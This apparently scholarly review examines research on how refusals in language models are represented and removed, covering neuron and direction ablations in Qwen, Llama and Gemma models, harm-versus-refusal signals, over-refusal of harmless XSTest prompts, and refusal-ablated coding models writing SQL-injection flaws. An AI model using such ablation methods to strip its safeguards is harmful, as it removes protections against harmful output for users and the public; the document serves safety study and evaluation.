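| Compliance | 3 | 0.6% | Asked for software to attack voting systems, the model mentions ethical guidelines and calls such software illegal |

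The hacking example shows why the researchers think only the form changed. Before the ablation, the model declined in one sentence and said in the next that hacking was illegal and unethical. After the ablation, it left out the first sentence, opened with the second and expanded on it. The bomb-making example follows the same pattern. In both cases, the edited model gives the person who asked no more help than the original did.

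Liu and colleagues infer that the model's safety has layers. They think training on human feedback added a refusal formula that depends on a few neurons, while the warnings come from earlier training on ordinary text and depend on much more of the network. The warnings persisted when they removed more neurons, and when they removed still more, the model argued against the premises of harmful requests. They call this arguing indestructible under the conditions they tested. However, they give no counts of replies for the larger ablations, so readers cannot tell how often the model warned, argued or did something else.

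*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* provides independent evidence that how a model refuses can vary separately from how often it refuses. The directions in that paper differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced, from citing a policy to asking for missing information.

A keyword rule would probably have counted most of the 296 warnings as compliance, since a statement that hacking is illegal contains no apology. The ablation would then appear to have made the model much less safe. Such warnings could explain why refusals fell sharply in Herring and colleagues' Llama models while rated harm barely rose. But they cannot fully explain the study's results, because rated harm rose considerably more in its Qwen models, the family to which Qwen3-4B belongs.

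In the sufficiency test, the researchers copied the neurons' activations into six benign prompts, and the model refused all six. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the neurons control only the wording, because here they determined whether the model refused. It would be more accurate to say that the neurons are enough to start a refusal but are not needed for the model to withhold harmful content, at least in the replies labelled as warnings.

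### How reliable the labels are

The three changes in the table add up to 395 of the 520 replies, or 76 per cent. Liu and colleagues state that the ablation changed 80 per cent, which would be 416. Adding the seven suicide-related replies they describe as firmer brings the total to 402, or 77 per cent. The rest may be changes that the paper doesn't itemise, such as replies that were unclear before the ablation and became warnings. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the count of three compliant replies.

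The 96 unclear replies matter much more. Liu and colleagues find them more concerning than the warnings because some begin to produce the requested article or story before changing course. The two extracts they print end too early to show any change of course. One is the opening of the climate article. The other, a response to a request for content that glorifies suicide, is a title and the first words of a story set in a quiet village. Either reply could go on to provide what the user asked for or turn into something harmless. If all 96 delivered harmful content, harmful replies would total 99 of 520, or 19 per cent, rather than 0.6 per cent. The labels don't show the true figure, which is probably between the two.

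Reply length could also affect the result. Liu and colleagues do not state how long the 520 replies were. In a separate test on the 16 prompts, they stopped each reply after 60 tokens, or roughly 45 words. If they used a similar limit for AdvBench, it would have cut off an article soon after its opening and hidden any instructions that followed a warning. Edited models sometimes give both a warning and instructions, as one of Arditi and colleagues' models did.

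The test with 60-token replies also seems to contradict the main finding, most likely because Liu and colleagues use "compliance" in two senses. They report that removing fifty neurons from Qwen3-4B "flipped" 12 of the 14 prompts it had refused (86 per cent) to compliance, compared with 0.6 per cent on AdvBench. In the same test on a small Llama model, they removed many more neurons and counted all 12 refused prompts as flipped. About half of those replies had degenerated, so the researchers must have counted any reply that stopped refusing, whatever it contained. On that reading, the Qwen3-4B result is consistent with AdvBench, where roughly three quarters of the replies lost their refusal formula.

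In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also report that a larger ablation on a Qwen model produced "compliance" on 15 of 16 prompts, but they again do not define the term. The result would be strong evidence against the claim that the model stays safe without the refusal formula if "compliance" means that the replies delivered harmful content, but it adds little if the term means only that they didn't open with a refusal.

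### Who or what assigned the labels

Liu and colleagues define their labels but do not state whether a person, a list of phrases or a language model assigned them, or report whether two raters would give the same reply the same label. Seven of the 17 suicide-related replies changed from "unclear" to "refusal" after the ablation, which the researchers count as an improvement. They attribute it to a partly separate set of neurons. When they repeated their search with suicide-related prompts, about two thirds of the neurons they found were the same as before. They suggest that the ablation removed neurons that soften the wording of refusals in general and left those specific to suicide intact.

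In the paper's printed example, the original reply begins "I am unable to provide information", and the edited reply begins "I cannot provide information". The rest of the sentence is almost identical. Most people would take both replies as refusals, yet the first is labeled "unclear". Elsewhere in the paper, replies that begin "I'm unable to assist with that request" are labeled "refusal". A human reader is unlikely to treat "I am unable" and "I'm unable" differently, but software matching replies against a list of phrases would if the list contained only the contraction. So at least some of the labels may have been assigned this way.

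If the replies were sorted by their wording, the results are weaker evidence about content than they appear to be. A rule that recognised warnings by words such as "illegal" would include among the 296 warnings any reply that called hacking illegal and then explained how to do it. The rule could also label harmless replies as compliance. The printed extract from one reply with that label contains only a condemnation of the request, so the group may include fewer than three harmful replies. And if changing "I am unable" to "I cannot" can change a reply's label, some of the changes in the overall count may also reflect only a change in wording.

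A comparison with random ablations would have helped to measure this kind of noise. Liu and colleagues did not generate replies from the randomly edited model, because removing random neurons changed F by less than 1 per cent and they thought a change in behaviour implausible. That is a sensible guess about whether the model would stop refusing, but small changes in wording are more likely, and the suicide example suggests that they can change a label.

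The firmer wording did not extend to every suicide-related request. In the example about glorifying suicide, the original model declined and called the subject sensitive, but the ablated model began the story. The paper does not give the outcomes for the ten other suicide-related prompts among the 17.

### Why the first token can mislead after an edit

In an unedited model, a reply that opens with an apology usually withholds the harmful content, so F can predict the whole reply from a single token. An ablation aimed at the opening can break this connection because it may change only the first few words.

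Liu and colleagues give a harmless example from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, in which they removed ten neurons that influence whether the model corrects false statements. When a user suggested that the capital of France was London, the original model answered "No" and named Paris. The edited model began "Yes, that is correct", but then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. A score based on the first token would count this reply as accepting the false claim, even though the reply corrects it.

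The researchers tracked the logit for "No" minus the logit for "Yes" at each token of this reply. A few tokens in, the difference was −4.55, strongly in favour of agreeing with the claim. Three tokens later, it was +4.02, so the edited model then leaned more strongly towards correcting the claim than the original model had at the start of its reply (+1.24).

The same problem may affect a larger result in the paper. On 200 questions containing common misconceptions, the small model corrected 51.5 per cent of the false claims with the ten neurons intact and none after they were removed. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they recognised a correction. If they looked at the first word, every reply like the one about France would count as a failure to correct. They acknowledge that a first-token classifier produced false positives in some of their other experiments, on reasoning, code and factual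 answers, and they plan to repeat those tests with a language model as the judge.

F can also fail because it compares only two groups of tokens, while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. Suppose that on a request about hacking, the refusal tokens have an average logit of 20, the agreement tokens 8, and the token "Hacking" 14. F is then 12, and the reply opens with a refusal. Now suppose an ablation lowers the refusal tokens to 12.3 and leaves the others unchanged. F falls by 64 per cent to 4.3, which is still positive and so predicts a refusal. But "Hacking" now has the highest logit, so the reply begins with that word instead. These numbers are invented, but a similar shift would explain why most of Qwen3-4B's replies lost their refusal formula after the ablation even though F stayed positive on average.

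Openings from neither group are common even without an edit. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, when Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse, its most frequent first tokens were "The" (31.2 per cent) and "To" (28.2 per cent). Liu and colleagues include neither in their examples of agreement tokens.

An earlier paper, *My Answer is C* (2024), found a similar mismatch on multiple-choice questions, where models' first-token probabilities often misrepresented the answers they wrote out. The researchers were especially doubtful of first-token evaluation for sensitive questions, which models are likely to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) deals with this by scoring the first token and also having a judge score the whole reply, on the grounds that an opener is "a propensity, not a guarantee".

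But the first token can still be a good guide to whether a reply is a refusal after an ablation. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) examined a model that accepts sound as well as text. All 300 of its refusals opened with "I'm", and none of its 180 compliant answers opened with "I", including 60 that an ablation had induced. To find out whether this is true of another model, researchers have to read or judge a sample of its replies after the edit, because checking the original model is not enough.

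### Other models and other edits

Liu and colleagues repeated the ablation on other models, but they sorted the replies by content only for Qwen3-4B. The comparison between model families therefore uses F and a few small counts of "flipped" prompts.

| Model | Fall in F with fifty neurons removed | Refused prompts counted as flipped | Replies sorted by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 12 of 14 | 520 |
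| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 5 of 12 | None |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | Not reported | None |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | Not reported | None |

The percentages are approximate. The paper's estimates range from 49 to 64 per cent for Qwen3-4B, depending on the prompts and on how the researchers combined the logits, and from 34 to 47 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. The order of the families is more stable than the figures.

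The ablation had no effect on F in Gemma-2-9B, however many neurons the researchers removed, or in Gemma 4, a later model in the same series. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way these models rescale each block's output before adding it to the internal state. They suggest that neurons in Gemma-2's earlier layers do carry a signal for refusal, but that attention cancels it before the model chooses its first token. The rescaling also makes their formula for choosing neurons less accurate, and they describe a correction. The lack of effect could therefore mean that no small group of neurons controls refusals in Gemma-2, or that the method did not find the right group.

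A model that is insensitive to one kind of edit can be very sensitive to another, so this result does not show that refusals in Gemma-2 resist editing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested Gemma-2-9B and two other models, and found that ablating a direction derived from safety refusals greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. That study used a trained classifier to recognise refusals, and its edit acted on the whole internal state at every layer.

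This also limits what we can conclude from the warnings that survived in Qwen3-4B. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested a larger model from the same series, Qwen3-8B, on 487 prompts. It scored the replies with StrongREJECT's rubric and counted any average score below 0.4 as a refusal. Ablating a refusal direction cut refusals from 60 per cent of the results to 8.5 per cent. A reply that only warned about the law should score low and still count as a refusal, so most replies after the ablation must have contained something more substantial. The researchers scored unfinished replies as zero, so cut-off answers could not inflate the effect. The model and the edit both differed from those in the fifty-neuron study, but the result makes it unlikely that robust warnings protect Qwen3 models in general.

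When a model reasons before answering, the first token it generates belongs to the reasoning rather than to the reply. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), researchers kept such a model's written reasoning fixed and edited its internal state only at the tokens that mark the end of the instruction or the end of the reasoning. At best, this reversed 43 per cent of refusals, considerably fewer than similar edits reverse in models that answer directly. The replies that Liu and colleagues print all start with the answer, so their result does not extend to models whose reasoning helps determine whether they refuse.

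The study also provides little evidence about over-refusal. Liu and colleagues ran the edited model on 200 benign prompts as well as the 200 from HarmBench, but they report no refusal rates or replies for the benign set. Their only benign results are for six prompts on which they induced refusals. It is therefore unclear whether the fifty neurons also control refusals that people would consider unnecessary.

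The researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company. The company's summary of the study, Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, repeats the 80 per cent figure but leaves out the three compliant replies. It attributes the model's refusals to a thin layer that an attacker could disable, and it recommends the company's filters as additional protection. The paper places the same thin layer over what it calls robust safety, and it describes the method as poorly suited to attacks. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that removing fifty neurons made the model answer most harmful requests.

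Unit 42 also proposes a "safety fragility score" for comparing models before companies deploy them, a ratio that estimates how much of the refusal signal still passes through neurons in the last layer. Across 13 models, the score accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in how far the ablation lowered F. It is only a rough guide even to that fall, since Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B had ratios of 0.62 and 0.20, yet F fell by 39 per cent in both. Whether a model with a high ratio gives more harmful answers after an edit matters more to a security team than the fall in F, but replies were sorted for only one model, which is not enough to tell.

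## Whether a model's internal signal of harm is the same as its refusal

After Liu and colleagues removed fifty neurons from Qwen3-4B, the model mostly stopped apologising but often still warned that a request was illegal. One explanation is that the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, and that removing the neurons affected only refusal. If that is right, we cannot infer from a fall in refusals which requests the model represents as harmful.

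The distinction also affects how developers would repair a model. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in encoded form, points out that a protocol could damage a model's representation of harm or only the model's later use of that representation. Developers can't tell which has happened from refusal rates. More safety data might help in the first case, and repairing the link between the representation and refusal might help in the second.

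"Harm signal" here means a number, computed from the model's internal state, that separates prompts labelled harmful from prompts labelled harmless. Both the harm signal and the refusal can differ from human judgement, even when they match each other. For example, a model could represent a harmless question as harmful and refuse it for that reason.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the chat models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Chat software wraps every request in a template, whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's text and the start of the reply. The researchers compared the model's internal state at the last token of the request with its state at the last token of the template. Both states can carry information about the whole request. But the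 closing tokens seem to matter for refusal in particular, because Llama 3 refused 96 per cent of a set of harmful requests with them and 58.9 per cent without them.

At each position, the researchers averaged the internal states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then gave any other request, with internal state h, the score

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless).

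Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. We can't tell from these two groups alone whether the score tracks harm or refusal, because harm and refusal always occur together in them. To distinguish them, we need requests on which the model behaved wrongly.

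| Requests | Average score at the end of the request | Average score at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted them | Mostly positive, like refused harmful requests | Negative, like accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused them | Mostly negative, like accepted harmless requests | Positive, like refused harmful requests |

The model's internal state at the end of the request correlates with whether the request is labeled harmful, and its state a few tokens later correlates with whether it refuses. This held in all three models, although in Llama 2 the correlation with refusal appeared only in the later layers.

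The prompts' shared style could explain part of this. All the refused harmless requests came from XSTest, as did some of the accepted harmless requests they resembled, and their similar style might put them close together however the model represents harm. But style doesn't easily explain why the refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones at the end of the template.

The researchers also identified refusals by stock phrases, which would miss warnings like Qwen3-4B's. For some of the harmful requests counted as "accepted", the model may have detected harm and withheld the content, which would make the harm signal and refusal look more distinct than they are.

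### A question that reverses the answers

Clusters show only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened. They took the model's average activation at the end of harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a harmfulness direction. They computed a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction to a model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of them, and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

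Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore designed what they call a reply inversion task. They followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Detecting harm normally leads the model to refuse, but in this task it should lead the model to say "Certainly". A direction that represents harm should then push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that represents refusal should push it towards "No".

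Qwen2 behaved as this predicts. The model normally answers "No" when asked about a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers report similar results for Llama 3, using a differently worded question.

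The opposite effects are causal evidence because the researchers changed the model's internal state while keeping the prompt the same. The effects also rule out the simple alternative that the harmfulness direction just makes negative words more likely. That could explain refusals in ordinary use, but not why the model produces "Certainly" here.

The comparison was not fully matched, though. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token of the input, including the template. Some of the difference in their effects could therefore come from where the researchers added them. The paper also reports no control with a random direction for this task.

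*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests that such a control matters. It reports that, when newer models did the task, adding a harm direction flipped 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In a repeat of the Llama test that included a random direction of matched size as a control, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore better for Qwen models than for Llama models.

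The same paper found that the directions for harm and refusal were nearly at right angles (cosine 0.16) in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. But in its wider comparison of four models, refusal appeared to depend on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

### Where harm and refusal come apart

The requests that Llama 2 wrongly refused had clearly negative harm scores, while many of the harmful requests it accepted had positive ones. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split with prompts designed to get around refusals. Some kinds lowered the refusal score but left the harm score high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harm score negative too, so an attack can also change the model's internal signal of harm.

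In the experiment most similar to editing a model, the researchers trained models further on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests barely changed. A model can therefore refuse few harmful requests after such training and still have an almost intact harm signal.

Other studies have found the same gap between a model's harm signal and its refusals without editing the model. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares requests made in conversation with those that reach the model through software tools. A harm direction learned in one setting separated harmful from benign prompts in the other, with an AUROC between about 0.73 and 0.94, although refusal rates differed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a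 randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the internal change that accompanies a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer.

The separation is a matter of degree. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions varies with depth, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. Researchers who compare them at different layers could therefore reach different conclusions.

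### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusal itself may not be a single signal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 kinds of refusal, including declining to help with a crime, declining because a request is incomplete, and declining because the model lacks a body or the right software. For each kind, the researchers computed a direction as Arditi and colleagues did, but replaced the harmful prompts with prompts that the model should not simply answer.

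In Google's Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech were close (0.92), while the direction from a general safety dataset was nearly unrelated to the one for incomplete requests (0.13).

The researchers amplified each direction on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. At the weakest setting they report for Gemma, the model refused 89 to 97 per cent of the harmful prompts and 20 to 29 per cent of the benign ones, depending on the direction. At the strongest setting, it refused 98 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 88 to 100 per cent of the benign ones. Amplifying any of the directions strongly enough made the model refuse nearly everything, so strong amplification does not make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

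One of the 11 directions was meant to represent over-refusal. But according to an appendix, it was derived by contrasting XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones, which would make it another direction for refusing harmful requests.

In a separate, more informative check, the researchers used only benign prompts and subtracted the average activation for those the model accepted from the average for those it refused. The result had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to 0.4 with the usual refusal direction, depending on the prompts. The two should be much closer if the usual direction represented refusal in general. The usual direction may instead contain much of the difference between harmful and benign requests.

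This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding of mainly refusal at the end of the template, where this study also measured. The disagreement could be because the studies used different models or because the benign-refusal direction was less stable than the others. Either way, researchers can't assume that a vector represents refusal just because an earlier paper used that name for a vector computed in the same way.

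### Can a fall in refusals identify a harm direction?

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, computed a harm direction for every layer of several models, at the last token of the prompt. Their formula is

v ∝ S⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe),

where the two μ terms are the average internal states for harmful and safe prompts, and S measures how much prompts with the same label vary. Dividing out that variation gives less weight to features, such as length, that differ widely among prompts with the same label. For harmful prompts, the internal state lay further along this direction in each successive layer. For benign prompts it showed no steady rise.

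To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they ablated it in a single layer on 200 disguised harmful prompts that the models normally refused.

| Refusal rate | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Ablation in an early layer | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Ablation where the harm projection rises fastest | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Ablation in a late layer | 88.0% | 86.5% |

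The fall of about 34 percentage points is good evidence that something in the chosen layer contributes to refusals. Ablating a random direction in the same layer for comparison would make the evidence stronger, because damage to a middle layer, in any direction, might matter more than damage elsewhere. Mohammad and Bayazıt report no such control for the ablation.

Even with that control, the experiment could not establish that the direction represents harm. Suppose it represents harm, and the model uses harm to decide whether to refuse. Removing it should then lower refusals. Now suppose it represents the decision to refuse. Removing it should lower refusals in that case too. In Bayesian terms, the evidence changes the odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio

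P(refusals fall | harm direction) / P(refusals fall | refusal direction).

If both probabilities are high, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly move.

There are also two reasons to suspect that this direction partly represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction in much the same way, and Zhao and colleagues found a signal of refusal rather than harm at the last token of a templated prompt.

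The converse test also fails, because a direction might represent harm even if ablating it left refusals unchanged. The model might not use that direction to decide whether to refuse. To distinguish harm from refusal, researchers need an outcome for which the two signals predict different results, which the reply inversion task provides.

The study's measure of refusal is also unclear. Mohammad and Bayazıt had Llama Guard 3 classify the first 50 tokens of each reply as refusal or compliance, but they don't explain how they converted its labels, "safe" and "unsafe", into those categories. If they counted every safe reply as a refusal, the fall in refusals reflects more unsafe replies, which is partial evidence that the model delivered harmful content. That still would not show what the direction represents.

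### Where the harm labels come from

Researchers compute every harm direction from labelled prompts, so the direction depends on those labels. Zhao and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench, and most of their harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. Mohammad and Bayazıt used the labels in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and do not say who assigned them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used its datasets' own categories to decide which prompts a model should refuse. It calls these prompts "harmful" for short, even though some are only incomplete.

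None of the three studies reports asking a panel of people whether the prompts were harmful. When researchers in this area use human labels, they tend to check something else. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses its authors' labels of whether replies were refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of less widely used languages, audited 600 of its refusal labels by hand but measured the harm signal against the benchmark's labels.

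How much this matters depends on how often a panel would agree with the dataset. If a harm signal matches the dataset's labels on a share a of prompts, and a panel would match them on a share b, the signal matches the panel on a share between

a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

Suppose the signal matches the dataset's labels on 92 per cent of the prompts (a = 0.92) and the labels match people's judgements on 85 per cent (b = 0.85, an invented figure). The signal could agree with people on as few as 77 per cent of the prompts or as many as 93 per cent. If b is unknown, a high accuracy shows only that the signal agrees with the dataset.

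Agreement with a dataset's labels can also be fairly easy to get. When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced their harm directions in Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, their detector still had an F1 score of 77.2, compared with 86.3 for the real directions. F1 combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms into one number, here out of 100.

The harm signal can also change considerably with the examples used to define it. Zhao and colleagues used the harm score as a detector on texts that OpenAI had collected for testing content moderation. The version based on Qwen2 identified 39.5 per cent of the hateful texts, and it rated an antisemitic passage about capitalism among the least harmful. After the researchers added a few examples from the same category to the prompts that defined "harmful", the detector identified 91.9 per cent, with no change to the model itself.

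Different kinds of harm also produced different directions. In the reply inversion task, subtracting a direction computed from hateful and violent requests made Qwen2 answer "No" to every request of that kind, while subtracting one computed from political campaigning requests did so for only 32 per cent. A single "harm direction" is therefore an average over the categories in the dataset.

### Prompts that only sound harmful

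The best available test uses prompts that the model gets wrong even though hardly anyone would dispute whether they are harmful. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a technique in financial trading, and how to "sever" one's employment. The model's internal signal would indicate harm on such prompts if it merely tracked refusal, but not if it tracked the meaning of the request.

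Zhao and colleagues collected the harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused and classified them by the harm score at the end of each request. The table also gives the results for harmful requests that the models accepted, since a detector that labeled everything harmless would score perfectly on the XSTest prompts.

| Model | Refused harmless: harm score | Refused harmless: Llama Guard 3 | Accepted harmful: harm score | Accepted harmful: Llama Guard 3 |
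|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 50.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

In all three models, the harm score classified the refused harmless prompts correctly more often than Llama Guard 3 did. This is the clearest evidence that a model can refuse a request without representing it internally as harmful. It also gives limited support to the human-agreement claim. People would presumably call these requests harmless, so on these prompts the internal signal is closer to human judgement than the refusal is.

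The sample may be very small. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, and the paper does not state how many each model refused. The percentages for Qwen2 would fit a set of only 12 refused prompts, with the harm score classifying 11 correctly and Llama Guard 3 classifying 6. The harmless average also included other XSTest prompts, so the detector had already been given examples of XSTest's style.

Mohammad and Bayazıt tested their detector on all of XSTest, including its unsafe prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score depended on the training data even on these relatively clear prompts. It was 93.7 when they trained the detector on WildGuardMix and 83.8 when they trained it on Aegis, another safety dataset.

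The accepted harmful requests are harder to interpret. Many came from SORRY-Bench, whose categories include potentially inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice as well as crime. The harm score for Qwen2 disagreed with the label on 45 per cent of these requests. The signal may have missed real harm, or a panel might also have judged some of them harmless, such as a request for ordinary legal advice.

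## Edited models tested on what their output does

People agree much more easily on whether a program contains a particular security flaw, or whether a model tried to open a confidential medical record, than on whether a request for legal advice is harmful. Some researchers have therefore given edited models tasks with a checkable result and scored the result as well as the refusal.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) applied this idea to harmless subjects. The researchers made models refuse questions on easily checked topics such as biology and mathematics, then used attacks to get past the refusals. The resulting answers were often worse than those the models could otherwise give. The researchers suggested cybersecurity as a field for similar tests on harmful tasks.

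The two main studies below remove refusal directions, as Arditi and colleagues did, rather than editing single neurons, so their results can't show what any particular neuron does. But the scoring depends only on the output, so researchers could also use it after ablating neurons.

### Asking for a security flaw

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) wanted vulnerable programs for training vulnerability detectors. Chat models that write code often refuse to produce such programs, so the researchers edited three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to remove refusals. They then asked the original and edited versions of each model to rewrite 70 samples of safe Python code with an SQL injection flaw, a common mistake that lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input such as a username. Each of the six models rewrote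 every sample three times, for a total of 1,260 outputs.

Three static analysers, programs that look for flaws in code without running it, checked the outputs. The same analysers had found nothing wrong with the 70 original samples, so a flag on the rewritten code should reflect something the model changed. Two authors then independently read every output that at least one analyser had flagged and decided whether the flaw was there. They initially agreed on about 90 per cent of these outputs and settled the rest by discussion.

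The table separates the 20 longer samples, which are web applications, from the 50 shorter ones.

| Model size | Samples | Refusals before the edit | Refusals after | Flawed code before | Flawed code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Longer | 0% | 1.7% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | Shorter | 6.7% | 0% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion | Longer | 73.3% | 0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7 billion | Shorter | 4.7% | 0% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
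| 14 billion | Longer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |
| 14 billion | Shorter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 96.7% |

The three edited models refused only once in a combined 630 outputs, so their refusal rates are nearly the same. However, the smallest model's code did what the prompt asked less than half the time, while the other two models' code did so about 90% of the time.

### Willingness and ability

Carleo and colleagues explain this by distinguishing willingness from ability. They call a model willing if it attempts the task instead of refusing, and able if the attempt succeeds. An unedited model that never produces flawed code may lack either one. The unedited 14-billion-parameter model refused every request, so its output did not show that it could do the task well. The unedited 3-billion-parameter model looked more capable because it produced some flawed code.

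The edit changed the models' willingness to write flawed code. In the largest model, this was enough to raise the share of flawed code from zero to around 90 per cent. The smallest model had hardly refused before the edit, and its results afterwards were within or close to the normal variation between runs. When it failed, it had attempted the task but got it wrong, often by copying the safe code and adding a comment, or by changing an unrelated part of the program.

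The 7-billion-parameter model's results on the longer samples show how the two combine. Before the edit, it refused 44 of 60 requests, and 13 of the other 16 outputs contained the flaw. In the terms of the identity that connects refusals with harm,

Before the edit, the model answered 27% of requests, and 81% of those answers contained a flaw, so about 22% of all requests produced a flawed answer (0.81 × 0.27 ≈ 0.22). After the edit, it answered 100% of requests, and 90% of all requests produced a flawed answer (0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90).

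The refusals contributed nothing to either figure. Nearly all of the increase came from the second factor. Carleo and colleagues conclude that the edited model does what the original would have done had it complied. The similarity between 0.81 and 0.90 supports this only weakly, because the 0.81 comes from just 16 outputs and from requests that the original model answered.

The researchers also describe willingness as something like a switch and ability as a smooth function of size. The data support separating willingness from ability better than they support either description. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused most of the longer samples but few of the shorter ones, unlike a simple switch, and the two larger models had almost the same success rate after the edit. All three models also belong to one family, and the researchers tested one flaw with one form of prompt. They ran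 compressed versions of the models on a laptop, and they acknowledge that compression may have hurt the smallest model most. Its success rate of 25 to 48 per cent therefore reflects these conditions, and a better prompt might raise it.

Ability also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues' edited Llama model has only one billion parameters, yet a classifier labelled most of its replies harmful. A model of that size may be able to write a deceptive email but not make a precise change to a program. Researchers who find little harm after an edit therefore need to know whether the model could have done the tasks they tested.

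### How far to trust the count of flaws

The three analysers gave conflicting results for 402 of the 473 outputs that at least one of them flagged. CodeQL tries to trace whether a user's input reaches the database, and it missed flaws in code that used less familiar database libraries. Bandit looks for database commands assembled from pieces of text, whether or not a user controls the text, and it was the only analyser to flag 125 of the outputs. A researcher using only CodeQL would have reported far fewer flaws than one using only Bandit.

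The human reading should resolve these conflicts, but the paper's figures suggest that it changed nothing. At least one analyser flagged 87 outputs from the smallest edited model, 188 from the middle one and 198 from the largest, and the paper counts the same numbers as vulnerable. Either every flag was correct, or the published rates describe flagged outputs and leave out the authors' verdicts. Every flag could be correct, because the models had instructions to introduce exactly this flaw into clean code. But the two readers initially disagreed on about one output in ten, so they would probably have rejected at least a few flags.

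The main result would hold even if all 125 outputs that only Bandit flagged were false alarms. The rates for the three edited models would then be 28, 70 and 69 per cent instead of 41, 90 and 94, so the smallest model's rate would still be far below those of the other two.

The study counts all 157 outputs that no analyser flagged as free of the flaw, although nobody checked them for flaws that the analysers had missed. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, give some idea of how many there could be. They had a language model propose possible flaws in 654 Python files where Bandit and Semgrep (the third analyser that Carleo and colleagues used) had found nothing, then try to exploit those flaws by running the code. They found at least partial evidence of an exploitable flaw in 95 files, or about one in seven. The 654 files came from collections of security-sensitive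 code and covered many kinds of flaw, including some that neither analyser ever flagged, so the proportion may be lower for SQL injection.

Carleo and colleagues argue that missed flaws could only make the effect of model size look smaller than it is, which is true if the analysers miss the same share of flaws at every size. But 123 of the 157 outputs came from the smallest model, and if its flaws took forms that the analysers didn't detect, the true effect would be smaller than the measured one. If one in seven of its unflagged outputs were flawed, its overall flaw rate would rise from 41 to about 50 per cent.

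A static analyzer can also pass about the same share of programs as people do and still be wrong about many of them. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had people label 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. People judged 61 per cent secure and the analyzer Semgrep passed 60 per cent, but Semgrep matched the human label on only 65 per cent of individual programs. It found 54 per cent of the flawed programs, and CodeQL, another analyzer, found 34 per cent.

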